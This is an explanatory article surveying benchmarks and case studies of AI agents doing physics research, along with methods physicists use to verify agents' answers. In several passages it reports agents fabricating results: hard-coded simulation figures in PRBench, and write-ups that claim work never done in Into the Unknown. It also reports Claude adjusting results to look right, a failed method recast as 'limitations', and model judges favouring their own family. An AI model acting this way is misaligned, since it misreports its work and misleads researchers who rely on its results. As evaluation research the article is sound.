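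The models still make mistakes on sound questions. The Yale team looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong at least three times in four, even after the corrections. One was to add three numbers known as symmetry factors. In all four attempts, the model found the right numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. In another question, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model treated the fragments' landing points as if all the fragments had landed at the same moment. The model lost track of the question in the first case and used a result where it didn't apply in the second, but it had the physics knowledge needed for both.

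### Problems with several parts

A slip of this kind lowers a score more when a problem has many parts and the solver gets credit only for completing all of them. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 106 problems in theoretical physics, most of which have four or five parts. In the 63 "Reproduce" problems, a model has to derive a published result from stated premises without tools or access to the paper. The 43 "Discover" problems change one condition in a published study, and the model has to work out which original arguments still hold and derive what follows from the change.

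The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol and four Chinese models: DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max. On the Reproduce problems, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88 percent of the parts right but completed only 68 percent of the problems. Most of the difference arises because completing a problem requires getting every part right. A solver that gets each part right 88 percent of the time, independently of the others, will complete a four-part problem about 60 percent of the time. Across all five models, 133 of the 315 answers were incomplete or contained an error, and 78 of these failed on only one part.

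On the Discover problems, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74 percent without tools and 79 percent with them. DeepSeek's model gained much more from the tools, rising from 56 to 77 percent. Across all the models, tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67 but left the number of conceptual errors about the same. This makes sense, because running a program can expose a wrong coefficient but won't supply a missing argument.

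PHYRD still consists of stated problems with reference solutions, so it may share some of the faults the Yale team found elsewhere. The Discover solutions deserve particular caution because they are new derivations rather than results taken from a published paper.

### Reproducing a published computation

An agent that reproduces a paper's results must also decide how to do the calculation. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, Peking University, 31 March 2026) tested this by giving agents 30 physics papers and asking them to write the code from scratch and recompute the main results. The calculations were simulations and other numerical work. Physicists from more than 20 research groups had first reproduced the results of every paper, so each task was known to be possible.

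The study compared six combinations of model and harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex ran in both Codex and another harness, OpenCode, while GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Minimax 2.7 ran only in OpenCode. Data accuracy counted for 60 percent of the overall score, code for 30 percent, and understanding the method and delivering all the required files for 5 percent each. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, with 34 percent in Codex and 28.5 percent in OpenCode. In Codex it scored 78 percent for understanding the method but only 21 percent for data accuracy. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers, which required more than 90 percent in all four categories.

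Many of the failures began with a small misreading. In a task about the forces between quarks, the paper used the letter k for the strength of one force, but the agent took it for κ, a different quantity common in modern software on the subject. Papers also leave out details such as where to start a simulation or when to stop it, and the agents tended to fill in the most common choices. The resulting programs often ran without an error message but gave wrong numbers, and the agents rarely investigated why.

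Sometimes the agents invented the numbers. In one task, an agent wrote what looked like a full simulation of a quantum material, but made the figures from simple decay curves with hard-coded values, although the instructions forbade this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift from their instructions over a long job.

The 34 percent score is now a poor measure of what agents can do, because OpenAI alone has released several stronger models since March. But the difficulty remains. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a reproduction test from October that covers several sciences, reruns each agent's work from scratch and marks only the results that reappear. The agents it tested often made good progress on the modelling but failed to validate their results.

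### Whole research projects

The tasks in *FrontierPhysics* come with even less guidance. The instructions describe the goal but not the method, as a professor might when giving a student a new project. Each task grew out of a project that took its contributor at least two weeks, and the contributors reported an average of about 270 days. They proposed 182 tasks, and the organisers rejected more than two-thirds. An agent has 10 hours to finish, and it makes three attempts at each task.

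An agent has to pass two kinds of check. A program compares its numbers with reference values, and a second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the paper and the record of the work to see whether they meet requirements that the contributor considers essential. Claude Opus 5.5 passed most often, in 27 percent of attempts, followed by Astra with 23 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol with 7 percent. Opus got the right numbers in about 77 of its 168 attempts, but 31 of these failed because of problems in the paper or in how the agent had worked.

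The Yale study raises the question of whether bad marking explains these scores too. The organisers and contributors checked all 168 attempts by Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting and found that nine marked as failures should have passed. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 15 to 20 percent, a much smaller change than on CritPt. The contributors' own papers and manuscripts scored 96 percent on the written criteria, so the criteria could be met. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the contributors wrote the criteria with their own projects in mind.

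The check also found that nearly half of Astra's failures (48 percent) involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough. Typically, an agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check was bound to succeed. Lack of knowledge and wrong calculations were not the main problems. About a third of the failures involved poor physical judgement, such as failing to see which source of error mattered most in an experiment. The literature and misunderstood or neglected instructions were each involved in about a quarter. Contributors often thought an expert would have understood their instructions, but it can be hard to tell whether the agent showed poor judgement or the task was unclear.

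### Follow-up papers

FrontierPhysics can compare an agent's numbers with known ones because somebody has already done the research. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, wanted to test agents on research that nobody had done. They asked 10 scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 papers the scientists had written. The subjects include plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. One follow-up is to find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes useless.

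Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's proposal, and a full list of conditions the follow-up paper had to meet. It had no time limit, and if it stopped, the team restarted it up to five times and told it to review its work. Nine agents each wrote one paper on every topic, for a total of 135. Astra then judged every paper four times against the scientist's conditions, and a paper passed a condition only if at least three of the four judgements were favourable.

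No paper met all the conditions. The judge found only one of the 135 complete, and 114 failed the integrity check. Of the 21 that passed, 11 came from Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Opus 5.5. In 90 papers the description of the work didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's records, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent hadn't completed.

Not all of this was deliberate deception. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of runs but left four of them out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a second program to check for missing runs, but based it on the same incomplete list. The second program reported that all 41 runs had finished, and the agent kept trusting that report in later reviews. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its new method had missed its targets and did worse than the old one on all three materials in a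 further test. Instead of improving the method, it wrote the paper and described the failures as limitations. This was not what the task required, though a scientist might do the same with a disappointing result. The team read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had judged its own work too leniently in 58 of them.

The score of zero is partly due to strict marking. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a plan written before the experiments. The judge found no missed scientific target in 52 of the papers. If meeting 90 percent of the conditions had been enough at each stage, 13 of Astra's 15 papers would have passed on integrity, eight on completeness and four on the scientist's own standard for success. No human researcher attempted the tasks under the same rules. Because the research is new, some of the targets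 may also be impossible for anyone to meet.

Using a model as judge adds some uncertainty. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, explains that the judge had to give a written reason for each decision and point to the evidence, which should help limit careless marking. But when the FrontierPhysics team tried Opus 5.5 as a judge, it was more lenient towards other Claude models. Astra may have similarly favoured its own papers in *Into the Unknown*, which would make its lead less certain. The overall result for AI would still be poor, since Astra failed all of its own papers too.

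### The scores compared

GPT-5.6 Sol took most of these tests, so its scores show how results differ between tests for a single model. It averaged 87.5 percent on the repaired CritPt, completed 68 percent of PHYRD's Reproduce problems, passed 7 percent of its attempts at FrontierPhysics, and wrote no acceptable follow-up paper. The marking becomes stricter across these tests, so the scores exaggerate the decline, but the work also changes. A CritPt problem states what to calculate, while an agent working on a research project has to make many such decisions and notice when one of them was wrong. Sous and colleagues met the same difficulty outside the benchmarks when they gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents of a kind that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents did not fully solve any of them.

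The table lists the best score on each test. The CritPt leaderboard score is current, and the others come from the studies themselves.

| Test | Task | Marking | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, original version | Solve 70 research-style problems without a harness | Software compares final answers with a secret key | Claude Fable 5.2: 35.7% |
| CritPt, Yale version | Solve 54 of these problems, some of them repaired, with tools | A model compares final answers with specialists' solutions | GPT-5.6 Sol: 87.5% |
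| PHYRD, Reproduce | Derive 63 sets of published results without tools | Every part must be right | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.3% |
| PHYRD, Discover | Work out what follows from changed conditions in 43 problems | Every part must be right | GPT-5.6 Sol with tools: 79.1% |
| PRBench | Recompute the results of 30 papers | An agent scores the method, code, data and files | GPT-5.3-Codex: 34%, with no paper fully reproduced |
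| FrontierPhysics | Carry out 56 research projects and write them up | Software checks the numbers, and an agent checks the essential requirements | Claude Opus 5.5: 27.4% |
| Into the Unknown | Write follow-ups to 15 papers | An agent checks every condition | All nine agents: 0% |

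## How physicists hand a calculation to an agent

Agents do well on fully stated calculations but badly on projects they have to plan themselves. Before the agent starts, a physicist who wants a usable result therefore has to decide first which problem to hand over, and then how to word the question, which papers and tools to provide, how many prompts to use, what budget to set and how many agents to run.

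### Choosing the problem

It helps to pick a problem whose answer the physicist can check. For his first project with Claude, Schwartz chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year theory student. Students at that stage in his department get a well-defined follow-up to an earlier study, with established methods and near-certain success, while more advanced students work on open-ended problems and have to find their own direction. Schwartz chose the second-year level because he was confident that he could do the calculation himself and check each step. He also reasoned that if AI failed at that level, it would certainly fail at the next.

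Most contributors to TheoPhysEval made such problems by changing some of the parameters in a calculation from one of their recent papers, rather than using an old result from their notes, according to Chandra and colleagues. Nobody can guess the new answer from the old one, but the original author can get it easily by modifying existing code. Supervisors often set this kind of exercise for students starting research, and it would work equally well as a trial for an agent. Someone with 20 similar calculations to do could first give the agent one they have already finished.

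When nobody knows the answer, the physicist needs another test of success. Anthropic recommends leaving agents to work alone on scientific jobs with a clear scope and clear criteria, such as rewriting a numerical solver or translating an old Fortran program into a modern language. A person then needs to check only occasionally. In these jobs, the new program can be tested by whether it reproduces the old one's output. A new derivation in theoretical physics usually has no existing output to match, so the physicist has to think of a test before starting.

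### Completing the question: the axion example

A problem that is perfectly clear to a specialist may still leave a good deal unsaid. One contributor to TheoPhysEval asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical low-mass particles that may make up dark matter, turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a dielectric (an electrical insulator). The contributor specified an ordinary, non-magnetic solid at absolute zero with no external electric field, and wanted the rate both for slow axions and for those moving close to the speed of light.

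A good answer to this would be a formula, but it would contain an unspecified function describing how the material responds to electric fields. To get a number instead, Chandra and colleagues added a paragraph of details:

| Addition | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The electrons absorb energy only at the plasma frequency, 16.6 eV | How the material responds |
| Natural units, in which ħ and c equal 1 | Masses, frequencies and rates are all in electronvolts (eV) |
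| Axion-photon coupling of 10⁻¹⁰ GeV⁻¹ | How strongly axions interact with light |
| Refractive index of 1.5 | How much momentum a photon of a given energy has in the material |
| Axion speed of 10⁻³ | The axions are slow, at a thousandth of the speed of light |
| Axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV | How much energy each axion brings |
| Two numbers, in eV and in a stated order | What the solver has to hand in |

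The first addition does the most. In symbols, it is

Im[−1/ε_L(ω, q)] = (π/2) ω_p δ(ω − ω_p)

The left side measures how readily the electrons absorb energy ω and momentum q. The delta function on the right is zero unless ω equals the plasma frequency ω_p. The electrons can therefore absorb energy only in units of 16.6 eV, by oscillating together in a wave called a plasmon. Real materials absorb energy over a range of frequencies, so a solver who used measured data would get a different number.

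Conservation of energy explains why the two masses behave differently. An axion with a mass of 25 eV has 25 eV of energy at rest, and its slow motion adds only about 0.00001 eV. It can create a plasmon and have 8.4 eV left over for the photon. An axion with a mass of 15 eV has too little energy to create the plasmon. The material can't make up the difference because its electrons have no thermal energy at absolute zero, so the rate for this axion is zero.

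For an axion of mass m and speed v, with coupling g, working through the calculation for this idealised material gives

Γ ∝ g² v² m ω_p (m − ω_p) if m is greater than ω_p, and Γ = 0 otherwise

A 17 eV axion, just above the threshold, would convert at only 3 percent of the rate of a 25 eV axion. Someone who put 15 eV into the first expression without checking the condition would get a meaningless negative rate. So the second mass tests whether the solver understood where the formula applies.

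The axion's speed, v, is also easy to mishandle. An axion has no spin, while a photon carries one unit of spin along its direction of travel. If the axion were exactly at rest, the photon and the plasmon would fly apart along a single line, and the process would be impossible because the plasmon has no spin along that line to cancel the photon's. A solver who set v to zero because it is so small would wrongly conclude that both rates are zero.

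These additions make the question clearer but also narrower. The contributor also asked about fast axions, but the numerical answer covers only slow ones, so a solver could get the fast case wrong and still receive full marks. The solver also has to know, without being told in the prompt, that physicists normally define this coupling with a factor of 1/4 in front of the interaction. Leaving it out would make the first rate 16 times too large.

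TheoPhysEval's team deliberately included values in its prompts for quantities that don't affect the answer. A physicist who just wants a result has no reason to do that, but should write down sign conventions, units and normalisations. Even this may not be enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 kept going back to textbook conventions after Schwartz had made it write down the ones he wanted. Using textbook conventions from the start, where possible, would avoid the problem.

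### Papers, tools, prompts and budgets

An agent with web access can often find the papers it needs, as the best ones did in TheoPhysEval. Physicists who already know which papers matter can point it to them. The first tasks in Schwartz's project were to review two earlier studies. He also had Claude run EVENT2, an old program that simulates collisions of electrons and positrons, to check its formulas against independent numbers. He advises physicists to move on from chat websites. For him, the real change came with Claude Code, which let the model open files and run commands.

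A harness built for physics may help further, especially with weaker models. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* raised the CritPt score of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 from 8 percent without a harness to 21.4 percent. This comparison doesn't show how much a specialised harness improves on an ordinary one such as Codex.

The physicist next chooses between giving the agent a single prompt and guiding it in rounds. One prompt is often enough for a calculation that would take an expert a day. For his longer project, Schwartz first tried a single paragraph that named the quantity, the level of accuracy, the derivation, the numerical checks and the final plot. Every leading model of December 2025 failed at the task. The request was fairly complete, so better wording would probably not have been enough. Working in rounds lets the physicist correct a step before others depend on it, but takes far more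 of the physicist's time.

Money is rarely the main limit for one calculation, as Astra's low bill in TheoPhysEval showed. A time limit is still sensible, because an agent on the wrong track can process an enormous amount of text without getting closer to an answer. Schwartz's longer project took more than 40 hours of computing on his own machine and 36 million tokens, about as many as Astra later used on all 50 TheoPhysEval problems.

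Finally, the physicist can run several agents at once, either on the same problem as a check or on different parts of it. Anthropic describes giving a team of agents an overall goal and letting them work on their own, and cites a project to build a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run) in which Claude worked across roughly 2,000 sessions. Agents can write and test many parts of a large program separately, but a derivation in which each line depends on the one before is harder to divide. Agents can still work on separate derivations at the same time.

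### The Sudakov shoulder

Schwartz's first project shows what guided rounds involve. It concerned the debris from collisions of electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. The C-parameter describes the shape of the debris in one number:

C = (3/2) Σ |p_i| |p_j| sin²θ_ij / (Σ |p_i|)²

Here p_i is the momentum of particle i, and θ_ij is the angle between particles i and j. The upper sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. Two particles moving in opposite directions give C = 0, while particles spread evenly in all directions give C = 1. Three particles with equal momenta, 120 degrees apart, give C = 0.75, the maximum for three massless particles.

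This limit makes it hard to use the theory of the strong nuclear force to predict how often each value of C occurs. The simplest useful approximation allows for only three particles, so the predicted curve stops abruptly at 0.75. The next approximation adds a fourth particle, which can push C past the limit. But it also introduces powers of the logarithm of the distance from 0.75, which grow without bound as the distance shrinks.

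The correction is roughly the strength of the force at these energies, about 0.12, times the square of the logarithm. That gives 0.6 at a distance of 0.1 and 5.7 at a distance of 0.001, where the correction is much larger than the quantity it corrects. Physicists call this part of the curve the Sudakov shoulder. They fix the problem with resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from all the approximations at once so that the total stays finite. Resummation requires a factorization formula, which splits the problem into separate pieces for the initial collision, the jets of particles it produces, and the low-energy radiation around them.

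Schwartz did the project with Claude Opus 4.5 in the last two weeks of December 2025. He wanted to find out whether prompts alone could produce a good paper, so he did not let himself edit any file or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in output from OpenAI's and Google's models if he had obtained that with text prompts too.

Schwartz first asked all three companies' models for a plan and had them merge the best ideas. Claude turned the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages, from the geometry of the collision to the write-up. It saved each task's result in a separate file and summarized each stage. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and Schwartz found that Claude did much better when it could look up earlier results than when it had to keep them all in one long conversation.

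The first pass through the seven stages, with most of the numerical work postponed, took about two and a half hours. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after doing only seven of the first stage's 14 tasks, so Schwartz told it to do one task at a time and show him each summary. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft.

Most of the remaining time went into making the paper correct. Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted some results to make them look right, and decided to check every step himself. The worst mistake was in the factorization formula, on which everything else depended. He spent hours confirming the mistake, although Claude fixed it after a short prompt. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to make. Claude did each in about five minutes, while he estimated that a student who didn't know how to do one might need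 two weeks to learn.

The paper came out on 5 January 2026, after 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student, and concludes that Claude made him ten times faster. The work took two weeks, so his estimate for working without AI implies a gain of between six and 11 times. Nobody did the same calculation without AI for comparison, but Schwartz has supervised many such projects, and even half the gain would be large.

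Claude did all the calculations except one integral, which GPT solved for it, but Schwartz supplied some of the physics. His rules barred him from putting his own equations in the prompts, but he could still use his expertise to direct the work. For example, only someone who understood the problem could have written the instruction to derive a new function for the jets from first principles, even though it contained no algebra.

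### BootLoops

For his second project, described in *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) "stopped fighting Claude" and looked for problems that suited it. Such a problem has held up one field even though another field already has a method for solving it. An AI model is well placed to make the connection because it knows something of every field, writes code well and reads quickly.

The project started in the summer of 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5. DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese summary of Schwartz's article, reports that he first asked the new model to gather scattered calculation methods into one set of programs. In about 20 minutes, Claude reproduced the results of one of his old papers, whose code had taken him weeks to write. It also pointed out that one of his steps was inefficient and supplied a better algorithm he hadn't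 known.

The resulting toolkit, BootLoops, was first meant for Feynman integrals, which are ingredients of scattering amplitudes. Each integral adds up the contributions of all the momenta that unobserved particles could have had in one version of a collision. The toolkit can often find a formula for the integral by ruling out other possibilities, without doing the integral directly. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the method in five stages.

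Programs first work out, from the diagram of the collision, where the integral could become infinite or otherwise singular. They then identify the type of function that could have these singularities and write down the most general formula of that type, with unknown coefficients. Symmetries and other exact conditions then reduce the unknowns to between a hundred and a thousand, and sometimes determine the answer completely. Next, the programs calculate the integral numerically at a number of points, to very high precision. The last stage is to find exact coefficients that reproduce these numbers.

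A decimal can reveal an exact answer. Suppose a calculation gives x = 1.644934066848… and the answer probably involves π². A program can search for whole numbers a and b that make ax + bπ² equal zero. It would find 6x − π² = 0, so x is π²/6. With only three or four digits, many other combinations would fit. If the same small whole numbers still work to 100 digits, a coincidence is very unlikely.

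Schwartz accepts a formula only if it agrees with a separate numerical evaluation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to find it. The toolkit has produced formulas that meet this standard for 30 integrals. Fifteen of these integrals already had published formulas, and the toolkit's results agree with all of them. Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other 15.

Claude plans the calculation, chooses the programs and runs them, but the programs compute every number. If a program it needs is missing, Claude writes it, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the collection. It wrote much of the collection this way, including many of the roughly 100 new programs for Feynman integrals. One program predicts how much memory a large calculation will need, so the user can check beforehand whether a computer can handle it. Instruction files explain when to use each program and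 how to test its output, and other companies' models can use these files too.

The toolkit spread to other fields because the same integrals appear there. Take a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that particular sequence is 1/1,024. If its bias x could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability is the average over all biases:

∫₀¹ x⁸ (1 − x)² dx = 1/495

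The result is about 2.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis, which is weak evidence that the coin is biased. Biologists compare possible family trees of species in a similar way, but with many more variables, and they usually have to estimate the integrals by random sampling. These integrals, like many Feynman integrals, are integrals of polynomials raised to powers, so some of the programs that calculate Feynman integrals can also calculate these exactly.

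DeepTech reports that Schwartz and 19 collaborators went through about 400 candidate problems in three months and completed 36 manuscripts in 18 fields. Some projects had little to do with integrals. Schwartz and two economists, for example, built a system that reran the programs behind 4,452 papers from leading economics journals and compared the output with the published tables. In 3,460 of the papers, at least one number didn't match.

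### How much supervision each project needed

The two projects needed different kinds of supervision. For the Sudakov shoulder, Schwartz managed the order of the tasks, specified the checks, went through the derivation and corrected the prose, sometimes sentence by sentence. For the integrals in BootLoops, he describes the human role as "setting the targets and the standards". He no longer had to judge whether a long derivation was sound before accepting its result, because a program could compare the final formula with an independent number. He still had to push Claude beyond the easiest class of functions, where DeepTech says it tended to stay.

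The integrals may have needed less supervision because Claude Fable 5 was a much newer model than Opus 4.5, the toolkit did the arithmetic for the model, and Schwartz had picked problems that were easy to check. Nobody has tried the old model with the new toolkit or the new model on the old problem, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The choice of problem seems to have been important in any case, because it is almost impossible for an agent to make a wrong formula pass a 30-digit test, but much easier to make a wrong resummed curve with uncertainty bands look right.

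According to DeepTech, Claude often claimed great discoveries in physics that were nonsense, and Schwartz could tell at once. He could not do this in ecology or genetics, so he took those results to specialists, who usually found the mathematics sound but the conclusion uninteresting.

In one project, Claude solved a 20-year-old equation from the neutral theory of biodiversity, in which chance alone determines which species thrive. It applied the solution to a closely studied forest in Panama and found that the mix of tree species was changing 4.5 times faster than the theory allows. The ecologist James O'Dwyer admired the method but expected most ecologists to be unimpressed, because they already knew that chance alone could not explain real forests. He suggested subtracting the part due to chance and studying what was left. That led to a simple model of the lives of trees, which fits the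 measurements well.

In a project on human genetics, someone who knew the field also had to change the question. Claude solved a formula from 1992 on how natural selection affects rare mutations and applied it to data from about 730,000 people. Schwartz wrote to three biologists, and his Harvard colleague Michael Desai proposed looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations instead. Claude then analysed 5.7 billion pairs in the genomes of 113 Gambians. Gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one, could explain about 95 percent of the departure from the standard model. The calculation needed little correction in either project.

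### Daily practice

Schwartz's daily work is less formal than his published projects, which were experiments as well as research. By March 2026 he was using language models in all of his research. He typically had four or five projects open and moved between them, reading the output and sending the next prompt. He had dropped the rule against writing papers himself, because he enjoys it and it helps him think. Most of the ambitious problems he tried were failing, which helps explain why he was not producing a paper every two weeks. When Kagan-Kans interviewed him in October, he had to count his sessions, and reportedly had about 20.

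Nobody running 20 sessions can give each one the attention that the Sudakov project received. If Schwartz divided ten hours of work equally among them, each would get half an hour. This could work well for calculations with a built-in test, or for agents that run for hours between prompts, but it would be risky for a derivation he had to check line by line.

Karch has gone furthest in using agents constantly, and his never stop. "I always have it do something," he told Kagan-Kans. Every day he has an agent check an old paper. This task is convenient to hand over because the paper already states the problem, the conventions and the claimed answer, and Karch knows the subject well enough to judge each error the agent reports.

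Others have been less specific about their methods. Maldacena acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. Edward Witten, whom Kagan-Kans calls the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in several recent papers. These credits are good evidence that leading theorists find the models useful, but much weaker evidence about how far an agent can work alone, because a physicist might thank a model in the same words for finding a reference or for carrying out a long derivation.

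Claude Opus 5.5 redid the Turkish physicist Emre Onur Kahya's thesis calculation in ten hours, and Kahya described the result in a post on X in October. The thesis was an excellent choice for a trial because he knew exactly what to ask for and could compare the answer with his own. However, the model may have seen the thesis or related papers in training.

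## How to check an agent's answer

A physicist who asks an agent a new question has nothing like Kahya's thesis to compare the answer with. Theorists had the same problem with their own calculations long before AI, and they have standard checks for it. Each check misses some kinds of mistake, so a result usually has to pass several before physicists can trust it.

### Units, limiting cases and symmetry

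The cheapest checks need only the final formula. Suppose two weights hang from the ends of a rope that runs over a light, frictionless pulley. Their masses are m₁ = 3 kg and m₂ = 1 kg, and the question is how quickly the heavier one accelerates downwards. An agent answers

a = g (m₁ − m₂) / m₁

which comes to 6.54 metres per second squared. The units are right, because a ratio of masses is a pure number and g is an acceleration. The formula also gives zero when the weights are equal, and g when there is no second weight. But if m₁ is tiny, the other weight should fall almost freely, so a should be close to −g. For one gram against one kilogram, the formula gives −999g. The agent forgot that the rope has to set both weights in motion, and divided the force by only one of the masses. The correct formula divides by m₁ + m₂ and gives 4.91.

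A symmetry check also reveals this mistake. Swapping the weights should only reverse the direction of motion, so the result should change from 6.54 to −6.54, but the agent's formula gives −19.62.

A formula can pass all these tests and still be wrong. One example is

a = g (m₁² − m₂²) / (m₁² + m₂²)

A wrong formula can pass several checks. For two weights hanging from a string over a frictionless, massless pulley, an agent might give the acceleration as g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²), when the correct formula is g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂). The wrong formula has the right units, and only its sign changes when the weights are swapped, as it should. It also gives the right answer when the weights are equal and in the limits where either is much heavier than the other. But for 3 kg and 1 kg it gives 7.85 m/s², which is 60 percent too high. Limiting cases don't test the values in between, and checking units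 can't catch a wrong sign or numerical factor.

### Numerical evaluation and data

A numerical evaluation tests the formula in the middle of its range. A program that applies Newton's law to each weight separately gives 4.91, which rules out both wrong formulas. But the program has to start before the mistake. If it starts from m₁a = (m₁ − m₂)g, the equation behind the agent's formula, it will return 6.54 and appear to confirm that formula. Many of Astra's failures on FrontierPhysics involved this kind of check.

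A measurement doesn't depend on the agent's equations, but it tests the assumptions and the calculation together. If the pulley is a solid disc with a mass of 0.4 kg, the real acceleration is 4.67 m/s², about 5 percent below the correct answer to the stated problem. A physicist who saw only the disagreement couldn't tell whether the algebra was wrong or the pulley was too heavy to ignore. In much of quantum gravity, there is no measurement to compare an answer with.

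Checking a second material with a known answer can help distinguish between the two explanations. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 redid the calculations in 111 published papers on the quantum mechanics of materials. For a single layer of tungsten disulfide, one paper reported a gap of 571 thousandths of an electronvolt between two electron energy levels, but the agent calculated 429. The agent's result for the related compound molybdenum disulfide agreed with the same paper to within 2 percent, so its general method was probably sound. Experiments measured the tungsten disulfide gap at 400 to 410, much closer to the agent's value. Huang introduced these measurements only afterwards, so the agent could not have adjusted its answer to fit them.

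### A second derivation

A second derivation can catch mistakes that no test of the final formula would reveal, as long as it doesn't repeat them. The cheapest way to get one is to use another AI model, but it will often make the same mistakes as the first.

Two studies of models as judges measured how much this matters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items in a language task. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. Had their errors been independent, this would have happened less than once. A standard formula converts the correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

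n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5. Using models from different families did not remove the shared errors. The correlation may be quite different for physics calculations, but at 0.39, three models in agreement would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

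A person is more likely to have different blind spots, and can also find a good idea in a bad derivation. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck on a problem about jamming, in which a disordered system suddenly becomes rigid. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude's first proof contained many errors, but its approach looked promising. Rather than just mark the proof wrong, Parisi and Zamponi worked through the approach themselves and arrived at a surprisingly simple solution.

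### Proof in Lean

For a purely mathematical claim, the strictest check is a proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. It can find errors that experts have overlooked for decades. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes such an error in particle physics. The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass, and many physicists study theories with two such fields. These theories make sense only if the energy of the fields has a lower limit. A widely cited 2006 paper stated a condition that was supposed to guarantee this limit but does not.

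Tooby-Smith set out to add this result to a Lean library as a routine exercise, and found that the condition was not sufficient. To see how this can go wrong, let K₀ stand for the size of the fields. For a given mixture of the two fields, the energy is

V = K₀J₂ + K₀²J₄

where J₂ and J₄ depend on the mixture. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy is −J₂²/(4J₄). With J₂ = −0.1 and J₄ = 0.001 this is −2.5, but with J₂ = −0.01 and J₄ = 10⁻⁸ it is −2,500. Every mixture can therefore have a lowest energy while the theory as a whole has none. Tooby-Smith wrote down a potential that satisfies the 2006 condition but has no lower limit, and verified this in Lean. The practical damage is probably small, because the failure occurs only on the border between stable and unstable theories.

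Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It would accept a proof that 6.54 follows from m₁a = (m₁ − m₂)g, even if that equation is wrong for the system. Someone still has to check that the assumptions describe the physical system and that the formal statement means what the physicist intended. Tooby-Smith used little AI and wrote the statements by hand, which makes an unintended meaning less likely. When an agent writes both the statement and the proof, a physicist should read the statement especially carefully.

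### The mistakes in TheoPhysEval

The table lists the main mistakes that Chandra and colleagues describe agents making in TheoPhysEval, and which of these checks should expose each one. "Offline" means the agent had no web search.

| Mistake | Agent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Used five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional black-string problem | Gemini, GLM | Put the formulas into Einstein's equations in four dimensions |
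| Computed lengths instead of areas in the same problem | Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek, all offline | Check the units of the entropy, with all constants written out |
| Copied starting data from a paper when the prompt gave different data | Opus | Compare the program's inputs with the prompt |
| Carried a sign error through four linked problems | GLM | Test the first result against known values before going on |
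| Rejected two solvable problems as impossible | Astra, offline | Ask for a proof of impossibility, and run the problem again |
| Misjudged how fast an infinite series converges | Opus | Add up more terms numerically |
| Built on the wrong set of solutions to an equation for waves | DeepSeek, offline; Gemini made a similar error online | Test the solutions against the conditions at both ends |
| Treated that wave problem as equivalent to another problem | GLM | Calculate one case of each and compare |

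The prompt set the black string's temperature to 1/(2π), which provides a quick test for the five-dimensional formulas. If the horizon is at u = 1, the temperature equals the steepness at u = 1 of the factor that vanishes there, divided by 4π. The steepness is 2 for the correct factor, 1 − u², which gives 1/(2π), but 3 for the five-dimensional factor, 1 − u³, which gives a temperature 50% too high. An agent could hide the discrepancy by moving the horizon to u = 1.5, so substituting the formulas into Einstein's equations is the safer test.

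Checking units should reveal when an agent has used a length in place of an area. In four dimensions, the entropy is an area divided by four times Newton's constant, which has the units of an area if ħ and c equal 1, so using a length would leave the wrong units. But theorists usually also set the curvature radius of the spacetime to 1, which turns lengths and areas into plain numbers, and the check no longer works. Checking that the final answer is a time wouldn't help either, because comparing two lengths also gives a time. Polling the five agents would have favored the mistake, because three of them made it.

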